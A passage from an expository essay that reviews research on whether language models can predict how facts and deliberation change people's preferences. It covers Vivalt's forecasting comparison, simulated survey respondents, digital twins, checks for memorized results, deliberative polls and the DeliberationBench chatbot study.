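Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, had six newer models forecast effects from each study's registered plan, without simulating participants. Almost all the studies were randomized trials. The models gave a number and a range for each effect. Vivalt used only papers whose results first became public in 2026, after each model's reported cutoff date. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations.

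The table compares forecasts for these papers by mean squared error, which penalizes large misses heavily. The last column covers the 19 papers with known standard errors and subtracts the error due to sampling noise.

| Forecast | Mean squared error | After subtracting sampling noise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 | 0.016 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.023 | 0.015 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.023 | 0.015 |
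| Fable 5 | 0.024 | 0.016 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| No change | 0.040 | 0.038 |

Every model had lower error than both simple baselines. GPT-6 Astra's error was 47 percent lower than that of predicting "no change", and 62 percent lower after subtracting the noise. The largest improvement was from GPT-5.1 to the other models, which differed little from one another.

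Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra also predicted the sizes of the shifts much better than GPT-4 did. The slope of the line relating their forecasts to the results was between 0.86 and 0.90. Perfectly calibrated forecasts would give a slope of 1, and forecasts double the actual shifts would give 0.5.

The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. Vivalt asked six models for ranges that should contain 80 percent of the results. The ranges from five of them contained between 75 and 83 percent, and those from GPT-5.1 contained 65 percent. Predictions with wider ranges also tended to have larger errors. For predictions of informed preferences, this may be as useful as a smaller average error, because it shows which predictions most need a real experiment.

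It is unclear how much of the improvement in predicting effect sizes comes from using newer models. Vivalt asked the models for the effect directly, while Ashokkumar and colleagues calculated it from simulated answers. Vivalt's studies are also different, mostly trials of economic interventions with outcomes such as whether a shop visitor buys something. The models had detailed plans to read for these studies, and tended to forecast those with longer plans more accurately. A survey experiment that gives people one fact about a tax could be easier or harder to predict than these trials.

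A third kind of test used an older model, GPT-4o, on foreign-policy decisions. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated three experiments by Kertzer and colleagues (2022). These varied whether a choice was described in lives saved or lives lost, how many people died in a military incident, and which side had proposed a deal. When GPT-4o had detailed profiles of the participants, it matched the human results on which treatments had a significant effect and in which direction. Without profiles, it showed an effect of who had proposed the deal that did not appear in the human results. In simulated groups, five of six effects went in the same direction as the human ones.

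The model predicted the sizes of the shifts poorly. For individuals, its estimates differed from the full human results by 0.22 on average, measured on the experiments' own scales. Estimates from a random quarter of the human answers differed by 0.086, and combining them with the model's predictions reduced this to 0.085. The comparison slightly favours the human quarter, because those answers are also part of the full results, but the model still added almost nothing. Zhu and colleagues recommend using such simulations to choose which treatments to test on people.

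Two of these experiments also show that predicting people well can mean predicting their mistakes. "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" can describe the same outcome for 600 people, and someone who reasoned clearly would not choose differently because of the wording. A model that reproduces the wording's effect on choices therefore predicts how ordinary people choose, but not what they would want under better conditions.

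### Predicting responses to information

Chopra and colleagues (2025) showed a random half of a group of US homeowners and renters a forecast that home prices would grow by 6 percent a year over the next ten years, and showed the other half a forecast of 2 percent. Participants then gave their own expectations. *Simulating Macroeconomic Expectations using LLM Agents* (Lin, Sun and Yan, 2025) simulated this experiment and two other surveys with Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba. For the home-price experiment, each simulated person received a real participant's characteristics and earlier expectations, along with social media posts from X.

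Lin and colleagues compared the shapes of the simulated and real distributions of answers. On their measures, where 1 means the same shape, similarity was around 0.8 in most cases and never below 0.5. The simulated answers varied less than the human ones. When the researchers removed one component of the simulation at a time, its results worsened most without the earlier expectations or the basic instructions.

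Without people's earlier expectations, a model can't predict who will move up towards a forecast and who will move down. How much these priors matter for average effects depends on the control group. If the control group reads nothing and α is the learning rate, the average effect of reading the 6 percent forecast is α × (6 − average prior), so predicting it requires a rough estimate of what people believed. If one group reads 6 percent and the other reads 2, as in this experiment, the average difference is 4α regardless of priors, provided that everyone has the same learning rate. A simulation without priors might therefore predict this difference correctly even though its distributions look wrong.

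A good similarity score also doesn't guarantee a good prediction of the effect. If most real participants changed their expectations only a little, simulated people who repeated their earlier expectations would resemble both groups fairly well but show no effect. Lin and colleagues also instructed the simulated people to rely on their earlier expectations if they were confident and on other information if they were not. This puts part of the answer into the prompt, since it specifies that confident people should have a low learning rate.

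Expectations are beliefs, but another part of the experiment came closer to measuring preferences. Participants imagined that they now expected faster growth in home prices and said how this would affect their household. Most renters thought they would be worse off, while most homeowners thought they would be better off or unaffected. The simulated people showed the same pattern. To predict what someone will want after learning a fact, a model needs to identify how that fact affects the person's goals, because the same fact can be good news for one person and bad news for another.

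### Realistic answers and accurate effects

Simulated respondents are often poor substitutes for an opinion poll. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a Pew Research Center report, found that they exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. A model can still predict the effect of information correctly when it gets the level of support wrong. If real support for the bus lanes is 50 in the control group and 54 among people told the fact, a model that predicts 70 and 74 is 20 points too high for both groups but gets the 4-point effect right. A model that predicts 52 and 52 is within 2 points for both groups but predicts no effect.

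In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) found that errors of the second kind are common. They used three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) to simulate an experiment that had tested 11 ways of changing beliefs and behaviour about climate change on 59,508 people in 62 countries. The models predicted individual answers almost as well as ordinary regressions fitted to human data, with average errors of 24 to 26 points out of 100, compared with 23 to 24 for the regressions. On average treatment effects, the models missed by about 9 points and the regressions by about 4. Across countries, accuracy on answers had a correlation of only 0.10 with accuracy on effects.

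Choosing a prompt by how realistic the model's answers look can increase the error in predicted effects. Li and Ji compared prompts on the control group alone, as someone would have to do before running an experiment. The prompt that gave the most realistic answers showed the model examples from similar respondents, but it increased the error in predicted effects in 8 of 9 comparisons. Another prompt asked the model to reason from a person's values to beliefs and then to norms. It reduced the error in 8 of 9 comparisons, but someone choosing by realism alone would not have consistently picked it.

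Li and Ji repeated the analysis on a 27-country experiment that told people about scientific consensus, which is close to a one-step idealization. Realistic individual answers did not reliably indicate accurate predictions of effects there either. Differences between countries accounted for about 54 percent of the variation in the size of errors in predicted effects, compared with 5 percent for errors in individual answers. A model that predicts well how Americans respond to a fact may therefore predict poorly in other countries.

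The same problem makes it hard to judge how much training a model on past experiments helps. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 US experiments. They trained open models on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40. They measured how far, on average, the simulated answers would have to move along the response scale to match the human distribution. For the best model, Qwen2.5-14B, training reduced this distance from 0.205 to 0.151 of the scale, an improvement of 26 percent. GPT-4o scored 0.174, or 0.161 when it was first shown a few examples. Before training, Qwen2.5-14B did no better than spreading answers evenly over the scale, which would have scored 0.203. The reported improvements are larger in the conference proceedings, at 36 percent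 over the untrained model and 15 percent over GPT-4o, compared with 26 and 13 percent in the revised paper.

These are gains in matching answers within each condition, and the study does not report how well the trained models predict treatment effects. On a scale from 0 to 100, a distance of 0.151 is about 15 points, while the bus-lane effect was 4 points. The predicted effect can still be accurate if the model makes the same error in both conditions, but it may have the wrong sign if the errors differ by even a few points.

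Training helped much more when the training data included other conditions of the same experiment. For a smaller model, LLaMA3-8B, the distance in new conditions fell by 71 percent, from 0.219 to 0.063. Data on how other facts about the inheritance tax changed support for it would therefore probably help most in predicting the effect of a new fact. But these data may mainly teach the model what people usually think of the tax, which would improve the predicted distributions without improving the predicted change in support.

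### Could the models be remembering the results?

Language models learn from text that may include the papers whose results researchers ask them to predict. If a model has memorized a result instead of predicting it, its success isn't evidence that it can predict the effects of facts that no one has tested.

Hewitt and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 was recalling published results by separately analyzing unpublished studies that could not have been in its training data. The correlation for these studies was 0.90, compared with 0.85 overall. The *Nature* study also found high correlations for studies that had not been published or posted by the cutoff date. If memory explained most of GPT-4's success, its accuracy should have dropped sharply on these studies. The slightly higher correlation for unpublished studies doesn't mean they are easier to predict, since the two sets may differ in their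 subjects or in how noisy their measurements are.

When Vivalt asked the models to report any results they recalled, they did so for some papers that Vivalt had excluded because the findings were already public, but for none of the papers in the test. These reports are weak evidence on their own, because a model may be influenced by something it read without being able to identify it. Vivalt's other check is more convincing, and it relies on the fact that papers whose results had leaked should be among the most accurately forecast. Vivalt removed the best-forecast papers one after another, up to about half of the papers, and every model still did better on the rest than a forecast based on the average effect in the other papers.

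Lin and colleagues make a similar argument from dates, since the data for the home-price experiment went online only after their models' training had ended. They add that the model could not reproduce the human distributions without the profiles and earlier expectations. This second argument is weaker, because a model might have memorized that people who read the higher forecast expected faster growth and still fail to reproduce how widely their answers varied.

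Another approach is to change the treatment and check whether the prediction changes too. When Li and Ji reversed the argument of a message about scientific consensus, the predicted effect on belief in climate change fell by about 4.5 points and the effect on support for climate policies by 3.7. A model that had recognized the experiment and repeated its published result would have given the same prediction for both versions. But the predicted effect on people's actions did not consistently follow the direction of the messages. The models also linked actions to beliefs much more closely than real people do, so they may have based their predictions about actions on their predictions about beliefs.

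None of these checks rules out help from similar experiments. A model trained on reports of Kuziemko and colleagues' estate-tax experiment can make a good guess at the unpublished results of a new one. This is legitimate, and a human expert would use the same knowledge, but a high score on unpublished studies may reflect how closely they resemble published ones. Researchers could test this by rating each new experiment's similarity to the nearest published one, then checking whether the models' errors grow as similarity falls.

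## Predicting how one person would change

Suppose Marta lives in the town that is planning the bus lanes. In the experiment there, hearing the parking figure raised support by 4 points on average, and a good model might have predicted this. But full-information theories are about what is good for a particular person, and Marta may not respond like the average resident. She might support the plan much more strongly, keep her opinion, or turn against it. Language models have predicted individual responses less accurately than averages. Predictions about individuals are also harder to check, because no experiment measures how much a fact changes one person.

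### Two models with the same average

Marta's individual treatment effect is the support she would report after reading the figure minus the support she would report at the same moment if she hadn't read it. Researchers can record only one of these answers, because she either reads the figure or doesn't. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. If a language model predicts both answers, researchers can check only one of the predictions.

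Random assignment solves this problem for averages, but it doesn't show how the effect varies between individuals. Two models of the residents could fit the average result equally well. In the first, the figure raises everyone's support by 4 points. In the second, it raises support by 10 points among 60 percent of residents and lowers it by 5 among the other 40 percent. Those 40 percent may be disappointed that the plan removes only a tenth of the spaces, having hoped it would clear most cars from the centre. The average effect in the second model is also 4 points (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4), but the first model predicts +4 for Marta and the second predicts either +10 or −5.

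The spread of the answers is only weak evidence. If the figure's effect on people is unrelated to how much they would otherwise support the plan, the second model implies that the standard deviation rises from 25 in the control group to about 26.1 in the group that heard the figure. With 1,000 people per group, chance alone makes the two standard deviations differ by about 0.8. If people who already like the plan are slightly more likely to be among the disappointed, the spread may not rise at all.

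A yes-or-no question shows the uncertainty most clearly. Suppose 50 percent of the control group support the plan, compared with 54 percent of those told the figure. Learning the figure may have led 4 percent of residents to start supporting the plan and nobody to stop, or it may have led 50 percent to start and 46 percent to stop. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that data of this kind can only put bounds on the share of people a treatment affects negatively, except in degenerate cases. Even infinite data would leave the range just as wide.

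An extra assumption can narrow the range. *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) describes earlier work that allows researchers to assume, for example, that a treatment harms nobody. In the bus-lane case, this would mean that the figure turned nobody against the plan, so exactly 4 percent of residents changed sides. But the researchers wanted to find out whether there were any disappointed residents, and this assumption rules them out from the start.

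### What researchers can test instead

Dividing people into subgroups narrows the range without that assumption. Suppose half of the residents drive to the centre. Among drivers, support is 20 percent in the control group and 10 percent among those told the figure. Among the others, support is 80 percent in the control group and 98 percent among those told. The overall shares are still 50 and 54 percent, but now the share of all residents who turned against the plan must be between 5 and 11 percent. Kallus shows that the more researchers know about people beforehand, the tighter such bounds become.

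Real subgroups rarely differ this much, and small differences are hard to measure. On the scale from 0 to 100, with 1,000 people per group, the standard error of the average effect is about 1.1 points. If the sample splits evenly into drivers and others, the standard error of the difference between their effects is about 2.2 points, so measuring that difference as precisely as the average effect takes four times as many people. In a typical result, from *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), the effect on persuasion looked larger among Democrats than among Republicans, but chance could easily have produced the difference (p = 0.40). A subgroup effect is also an average, so even if drivers' support falls by 3 points on average, some drivers may have become keener on the plan.

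Researchers can also ask everyone's opinion twice and tell some people the fact in between. This shows how each person's answer changed, and the control group shows how much answers change without the fact. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that 8.1 percent of people's answers moved to the other side of the scale's midpoint within ten days. If 12 percent of people switch sides after learning a fact and 8 percent switch without it, the fact probably had some effect, but researchers can't tell which of the 12 percent switched because of it, since many would have switched anyway.

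On a finer scale, random variation easily hides one person's response. In one large survey that asked people the same questions about four weeks apart, the correlation across people between their first and second answers to the same question was 0.61. If support for the bus lanes is equally stable and has a standard deviation of 25 points, the change in a person's answer has a standard deviation of about 22 points, even if they learn nothing. A real effect of +10 or −5 points could not be detected from Marta's two answers.

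The most useful test of a model is to predict each person's response before the experiment, then check whether those predicted to move more do so on average. This test can distinguish between the two models of the town. If everyone moves by 4 points, the true effect will be the same in any groups chosen in advance. If instead 60 percent move up and 40 percent move down, and a forecaster classifies 70 percent of each kind correctly, the people expected to move up will gain 6.7 points on average and the others 0.9. With 1,000 people told the fact and 1,000 not told, that difference of 5.8 points has a standard error of about 2.2, so researchers could probably detect it.

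If the two predicted groups respond equally, people may respond alike, or the forecaster may be unable to tell who responds differently. Even if the groups differ as predicted, the result provides little information about any one person. In this example, 22 percent of the people expected to move up instead move down, and the experiment can't identify them.

### How well digital twins predict people's answers

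A digital twin is a language model that receives detailed data about one real person and answers questions as that person would. Toubia and colleagues (2025) made digital twins from Twin-2K-500, a survey in which 2,058 Americans answered more than 500 questions. The twins answered other questions with an average accuracy of 72 percent. When people answered the same questions a second time, they matched their own earlier answers with an accuracy of about 82 percent, so the twins were 88 percent as accurate as the people themselves.

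In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms. The researchers compared twins that had each person's full record with simpler predictions. Accuracy in the table below is 1 minus the average distance between the predicted and real answers, as a share of the scale. The correlation, averaged across outcomes, measures how well the predictions distinguish people who answered the same question.

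| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic characteristics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full record improved accuracy by only 0.014 over a generic model, and the improvement over demographic characteristics alone was not significant. The record helped more with distinguishing people, but the correlation was still low, at 0.20. These results are for GPT-4.1. The highest correlation in any version, including those using other models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, was 0.232.

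*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared such models with an even simpler forecast, the average of other people's answers to the same question. The average was more accurate than the language model in all four datasets. On the Twin-2K-500 questions, it scored 75.56, the twins scored 72.65, and people's own repeated answers scored 81.63. A forecast that is the same for everyone therefore reached about 93 percent of the human benchmark, so the twins' 88 percent is not evidence that they captured anything about individuals.

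Ahn and colleagues then subtracted the average answer to each question, leaving only the differences between people. The models' predictions explained between 1.8 and 10.8 percent of this variation. No forecaster could explain all of it, because people's answers also vary at random, but the repeated answers in Twin-2K-500 show that about 61 percent of it is stable. The twins explained 5.3 percent, or about 9 percent of what a perfect forecaster could.

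Most of this stable variation is specific to the question. A person's stable responses to particular questions account for 54.8 percent of the variation, while the tendency of some people to give higher answers than others to nearly everything accounts for only 6.4 percent. Similarly, knowing that Marta is generally easy to persuade would help a little in predicting her response to the parking figure, but knowing what she thinks about parking would probably help more.

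### Why accurate answers can hide missed changes

Suppose the second model of the town is correct and every resident's support starts at 50. After learning the figure, 60 percent of them move to 60 and the rest move to 45. A forecaster who predicts 54 for everyone misses by 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 9 = 7.2 points on average. On the measure used in the twin studies, the forecaster is about 93 percent accurate, despite getting the direction of change wrong for 40 percent of the residents.

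A good correlation with people's answers can also be misleading. If a twin's data show that one resident cycles everywhere and another drives everywhere, the twin can correctly predict that the cyclist supports the bus lanes more, whether or not residents see the parking figure. Its answers may then correlate well with the real ones in both conditions, even though it predicts no change for either person.

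In *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments*, Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2026) tested a method that gives accurate results only if the twins' errors are similar in both conditions. They used two experiments on default options, one about organ donation and one about green energy, each with 600 of the people in the twin data. Some participants had to opt in and others had to opt out. For each person, GPT-5.4 simulated the answer the person would have given in the other condition. The researchers used the difference between the real and simulated answers to estimate the effect on that person, then averaged these estimates.

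The human answers alone gave average effects of about 4 percentage points for organ donation (too small to distinguish from zero) and 25 points for green energy. When the twins supplied the missing answers, the estimates were −28 and −20 points. With two groups of equal size, half of any difference between the twins' average errors in the two conditions goes into the estimate. The organ-donation estimate was 32 points too low, so the twins' errors must have differed between the conditions by about 64 points. Individual estimates that are this far off on average can't be trusted for any one participant.

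When the researchers used the same predictions only to adjust for chance differences between the groups, the estimated effects stayed at 4 and 25 points, and their variance fell by 2 percent for organ donation and 14 percent for green energy. This method works because the comparison between the two conditions comes from random assignment, not from the twin.

Like simulated control groups, twins may draw on knowledge that the people they represent lack. Peng and colleagues found that their twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly when the real people did not.

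### Predicting who changes their mind

*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) compared individual people's changes in belief with language models' simulations of those changes. In the original study, people rated how far they believed a statement about immigration or energy, saw other participants' ratings, and could then revise their own. The researchers had 12 open models simulate 341 of these people going through the same steps. The models' changes correlated only weakly with those of the people they represented. Most models also moved more towards other participants' opinions than people did.

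This is a harsh test in some ways. The models had only demographic characteristics and a short personality profile, and even a perfect forecast of how people like Marta respond on average would correlate imperfectly with her own noisy change. Participants also learned what other people believed rather than facts about the issue. Someone who moves towards the majority may just be conforming, and Brandt would not have counted that as an improvement.

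*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used arguments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Posters award a delta symbol to replies that change their mind. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. Eight language models read each reply separately and judged whether it would change the poster's view.

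The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Because half of the replies had succeeded, kappa equals twice the share of correct judgments minus 1. The best model was right about 59 percent of the time and the worst about 54 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

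GPT-5.5 was also one of the models in Vivalt's comparison, where it predicted average treatment effects nearly as accurately as the best model. The two tests differ in many ways besides whether they concern groups or individuals, but the contrast in results is a reason not to assume that a model that predicts average effects well can also predict how one person would change.

Even the best forecaster might not do very well at this task. A poster may find two replies equally good and reward only the first one they read, or be persuaded by an unmarked reply after further discussion. The models also had no information about the posters beyond the post itself. Without a comparison with human judges who read the same material, it is unclear how far a kappa of 0.178 falls below what is achievable.

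The data are also observational. Nobody randomly assigned replies to posters, so a delta shows that a poster credited a reply, but not what the poster would have thought without it. The poster may already have been having doubts. Replies can also persuade through emotion or apparent authority, so a correct prediction would not necessarily identify a better-informed preference.

Still, some of the models' errors are systematic. Replies that used words absent from the original post were more likely to persuade people but less likely to persuade the models, which is worrying for anyone predicting the effect of new information. All eight models also predicted fewer changes of mind when they judged as outside observers instead of playing the poster. With this switch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's rate of wrongly predicting a change fell from 38 to 9 percent of all cases, while its rate of missing a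 real change rose from 8 to 38 percent. A developer could therefore make simulated people seem open-minded or stubborn by changing the point of view in the prompt.

### Could richer data or training help?

Some twins distinguish people much better. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, made twins of 500 participants in a long-running German survey that asks about work, family and income, among other subjects. They tested the twins on 183 questions withheld from the models. The best accuracy was 78.8 percent, and the best correlation across people was 0.59, about three times the average in the 19 studies by Peng and colleagues. Giving the models more of a person's earlier answers improved both measures, though the gains became smaller.

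The withheld questions came from the same survey as the data used to build the twins, which probably made the answers easier to predict. Someone's satisfaction with their income is easier to predict from answers about income and work than from a personality test. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites a similar limit in work by Kim and Lee, who trained a language model on a long-running US survey. Their model predicted people's missing answers well, but did less well on questions that had never been in the survey. Predicting idealized preferences is closer to the second case, since nobody has asked Marta what she would think after learning a fact she doesn't know.

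Choosing the relevant data can work better than adding more. Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, predicted whether people would buy certain products at certain prices. They replaced each person's long survey record with a few answers about restraint in spending and liking for distinctive brands, plus rules for when these should matter. Learning from 20 people and 20 products, they predicted the choices of 30 other people about 20 other products. Accuracy rose from 57 to 62 percent against one set of answers and from 56 to 63 percent against a repeat of the same questions, though the test was small. People agreed with their own earlier choices 85 percent of the time, so the predictions could still improve considerably.

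Ahn and colleagues' results also suggest that relevance matters. On ten questions about policies, the twins captured about a quarter of the stable variation specific to each question, but on 29 other questions they captured almost none. This is encouraging because information experiments usually measure opinions about policies, although Peng and colleagues found lower correlations than usual on political subjects. The survey records also contain useful information that the twins don't capture. In Twin-2K-500, an ordinary regression trained on other people's answers to the same question explained 15.4 percent of the differences between people, compared with 5.3 percent for the language model. The comparison is uneven because the language model was given no such answers.

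Training language models on human answers has had less success so far. In the 19 studies, training GPT-4.1 increased the spread of its answers from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread. But the trained model captured less of what was specific to each person and question than the untrained model did. Too often, its answers differed between people in ways that the real people's answers did not.

Training a model on how people's answers change may work better than training it on the answers themselves. The toy calculation for Marta suggests which data to collect, since her response to a fact about a tax depends on what she believed before, how much she trusts the source, and how much she cares about the ends the tax serves. Asking people about these directly could be more useful than asking hundreds of questions about their personalities. Lin and colleagues' simulation of home-price expectations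 fits this idea, since it relied heavily on people's earlier expectations. Suppose a model with such data predicted that a new fact would move some people up and others down, and a randomized experiment confirmed the difference between the two groups. That would be much better evidence that the model can predict how individuals change than high accuracy on answers.

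## Real and simulated deliberation as a longer step

Suppose Marta spends a weekend at a hotel with several hundred randomly chosen residents of her town. She reads arguments for and against the bus lanes, discusses them with a dozen strangers, and questions a transport planner and a shopkeeper who disagree. If her opinion has changed by Sunday, the new one is better evidence of what she would want with full information than an opinion she formed after reading one sentence with a parking figure. But it is also much harder to tell what changed her mind.

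The political scientist James Fishkin devised this kind of event, the deliberative poll, in 1988. *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, from Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University, counts more than 150 of them in over 50 countries and jurisdictions. It describes the resulting changes in opinion as "the conclusions the public would reach" if people had the opportunity to become more informed and engaged. Like Thurgood Marshall's, this is a claim about idealized preferences, but here the organizers try to create the better conditions.

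### What a weekend adds to a fact

Fishkin and Luskin describe the "deliberative treatment" as a bundle of balanced briefing materials, moderated small-group discussions, and sessions with competing experts and politicians. In the earlier notation, Marta undergoes F many times. She may also undergo some G-type changes, because she has to answer objections and practises weighing considerations against each other. A neighbour who describes crossing the town in a wheelchair may give her the vivid knowledge that Brandt and Railton ask for, which a survey screen rarely provides.

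A deliberative poll is therefore a longer step toward idealization than learning a single fact, but it also exposes people to more influences that don't count as idealization. Marta may defer to the planner because of the planner's title, or soften her opinion because she has come to like the people at her table.

Organizers try to limit these influences. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes America in One Room, which brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. The voters discussed 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. An advisory committee whose members held differing political views checked the briefing materials. Moderators learned to hide their opinions, and the discussion groups never voted or tried to reach agreement. Participants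 rated each proposal from 0 to 10 in a confidential questionnaire before the event and again at the end.

### Comparing deliberators with other people

Answers can change between two questionnaires for reasons other than deliberation, such as news in the meantime or answering the same questions twice. In a 2022 online poll, a control group only filled in the two questionnaires, and its answers still moved closer together on 69 of 71 questions. Without that group, the organizers might have credited deliberation with creating agreement.

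America in One Room had a control group of 844 people, whose opinions changed very little. But the researchers recruited this group separately instead of randomly deciding which volunteers would go to Dallas. Like the students who chose death penalty courses, the people who went may have been unusually ready to change their minds.

A poll in Tanzania avoided this problem. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse* (2020), Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues surveyed 2,001 adults about what the country should do with newly discovered natural gas. They randomly chose 702 people to watch a half-hour video with arguments for and against several policies. They then invited 401 of these viewers, also chosen at random, to a two-day deliberative event in Dar es Salaam, and 370 came. The researchers interviewed people again by phone some weeks later.

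The video alone had no significant effect on any of five indices of policy opinion. Among people also invited to deliberate, support for selling the gas abroad rose by nearly 0.3 standard deviations, support for spending the revenue on social services rather than infrastructure rose by about 0.3, and support for handing the money out as cash fell by about as much. The comparison slightly understates the effect of attending because it includes the 31 invitees who did not attend.

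Part of the effect of deliberation may come from extra facts that participants picked up from experts and from each other, so it is not clear evidence that facts don't change minds. People invited to deliberate seem to have learned more than those who only saw the video. Their scores on a quiz about the gas rose by over 0.3 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 for the video group, though the researchers report that the two gains are not statistically distinguishable.

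The Tanzanian results also help test whether deliberators simply absorb the opinions of respectable people. Participants moved towards the country's policy elites in opposing cash payments, but they still wanted to spend the gas revenue quickly, against the International Monetary Fund's traditional advice to save it. Their opinions did not move towards those of their moderators, whom the researchers had randomly assigned to groups, or those of their group's initial majority. This is good evidence against some kinds of social pressure, but comparing groups can't rule out the influence of the experts, who spoke to everyone.

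### How far opinions move

Opinions often change much more in deliberative polls than after people learn a single fact. The Deliberative Democracy Lab lists 38 results from seven polls, and the average change, up or down, is 16 percentage points. In South Korea in 2011, support for continuing humanitarian aid to the North regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43 to 78 percent. The 38 results are selected and lack control groups, so the typical effect is probably smaller than 16 points.

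In America in One Room, Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 percent, and Democratic support for giving every newborn a government-funded bond fell from 62 to 21 percent. The two parties' average positions moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals that had divided them most sharply.

The estate tax was an exception. On a scale from 0 to 10, average support for repealing it went from 3.33 to 3.27 among Democrats and from 5.66 to 5.42 among Republicans, and neither change was significant. In Kuziemko and colleagues' experiment, support for increasing the tax rose by 11 percentage points after participants read four sentences about who pays it. One possible reason for the difference is that the Dallas questionnaire stated that the tax applied to individuals worth at least $11 million, so participants may have learned the most important fact before they travelled to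 Dallas.

The changes also faded. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) combined answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a single left-right score. Ten months after the event, participants had moved a long way back towards their original positions, and the remaining change disappeared when compared with the control group. The researchers reply that a public consultation needs people's judgments while the arguments are fresh. As with single facts, this reply is convincing only if participants had forgotten the arguments by then.

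### People who change places

An average can stay the same even when the people in it change their views. If Marta's support for the bus lanes goes from 3 to 7 and her neighbour's goes from 7 to 3, they have swapped sides, but their average is still 5.

Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, looked for such changes in online deliberative polls. They used Kendall's τ, which compares the order of people's answers before and after. It is 1 if everyone keeps the same place relative to everyone else, and about 0 if the new order has nothing to do with the old one. The share of pairs of people who swap places is

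(1 − τ)/2.

Two of the polls, one from 2022 on rules for virtual worlds and one from 2023 on generative AI, had randomly assigned control groups.

| Poll | People who deliberated | Median τ, deliberators | Median τ, controls | Pairs that swapped, deliberators | Pairs that swapped, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 6,342 | 0.248 | 0.296 | 37.6% | 35.2% |
| 2023 | 1,529 | 0.327 | 0.385 | 33.7% | 30.8% |

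Deliberators changed places more than controls did on 69 of 71 questions in the first poll and 41 of 44 in the second. The difference is very consistent but small, at two or three extra pairs in every hundred. Most of the swapping happens without deliberation, because people answer differently on different days and the method breaks ties at random.

Goyal and colleagues interpret the extra swapping as a sign that participants reconsidered their opinions. They may be right, but τ would also fall if people answered more carelessly after hours of online discussion. Identifying which individuals changed because of what they learned poses the same difficulty here as it does with a single fact.

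The third poll had no control group, but its transcripts give some idea of what changes people's views. In the poll, 617 participants from 38 American colleges and universities discussed eight proposals in small groups. GPT-4o scored whether each statement opposed the proposal (0), was neutral (1) or supported it (2). When a group's average score was one point higher, its members' support rose by an additional 1.6 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Even among members who never spoke on the proposal, the difference was 1.2 points.

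The relationship was stronger in groups that gave more examples and anecdotes, but there was no sign that it was stronger in groups that introduced more new ideas. If people mainly changed their minds because they learned new things, one might expect new ideas to matter more. However, the measure of novelty may be poor, since it relied on scores from an earlier model, GPT-4. The relationship also may not be causal, because a briefing that persuaded people would lead them to speak in favour too. If it is causal, Marta's "informed" opinion depends partly on which strangers are in her group.

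### Conversations with AI as another route

Hearing facts and arguments from a chatbot costs much less than a weekend of deliberation in Dallas. Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, tested whether it changes opinions in a similar way. They took 65 proposals from four earlier US deliberative polls and asked 4,088 Americans for their opinions before and after a conversation with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. They then compared the changes with those of people who had deliberated, so both sets of changes came from real people rather than from model predictions.

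Three-quarters of participants, chosen at random, discussed the policy topic for about ten minutes on average. The others chatted about travel. This control was especially important because half of the topics concerned how chatbots should behave, and simply using one might change someone's opinion on that.

Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the conversations. The association was statistically significant for the proposals about American politics (p = 0.02) and for those about chatbots (p = 0.01). Among people who had talked about travel, it was not significant for either set. The six models had similar effects, even though participants found some much more enjoyable than others.

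Hewitt and colleagues conclude that discussing the topic, rather than using a chatbot, caused the resemblance to the polls. That is plausible, but the travel group was a third the size of the other group, so its average changes were noisier and a real association would have been harder to detect.

The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on the 0 to 10 scale in the deliberative polls. After the conversations, it was 0.03 points wider, which is indistinguishable from no change.

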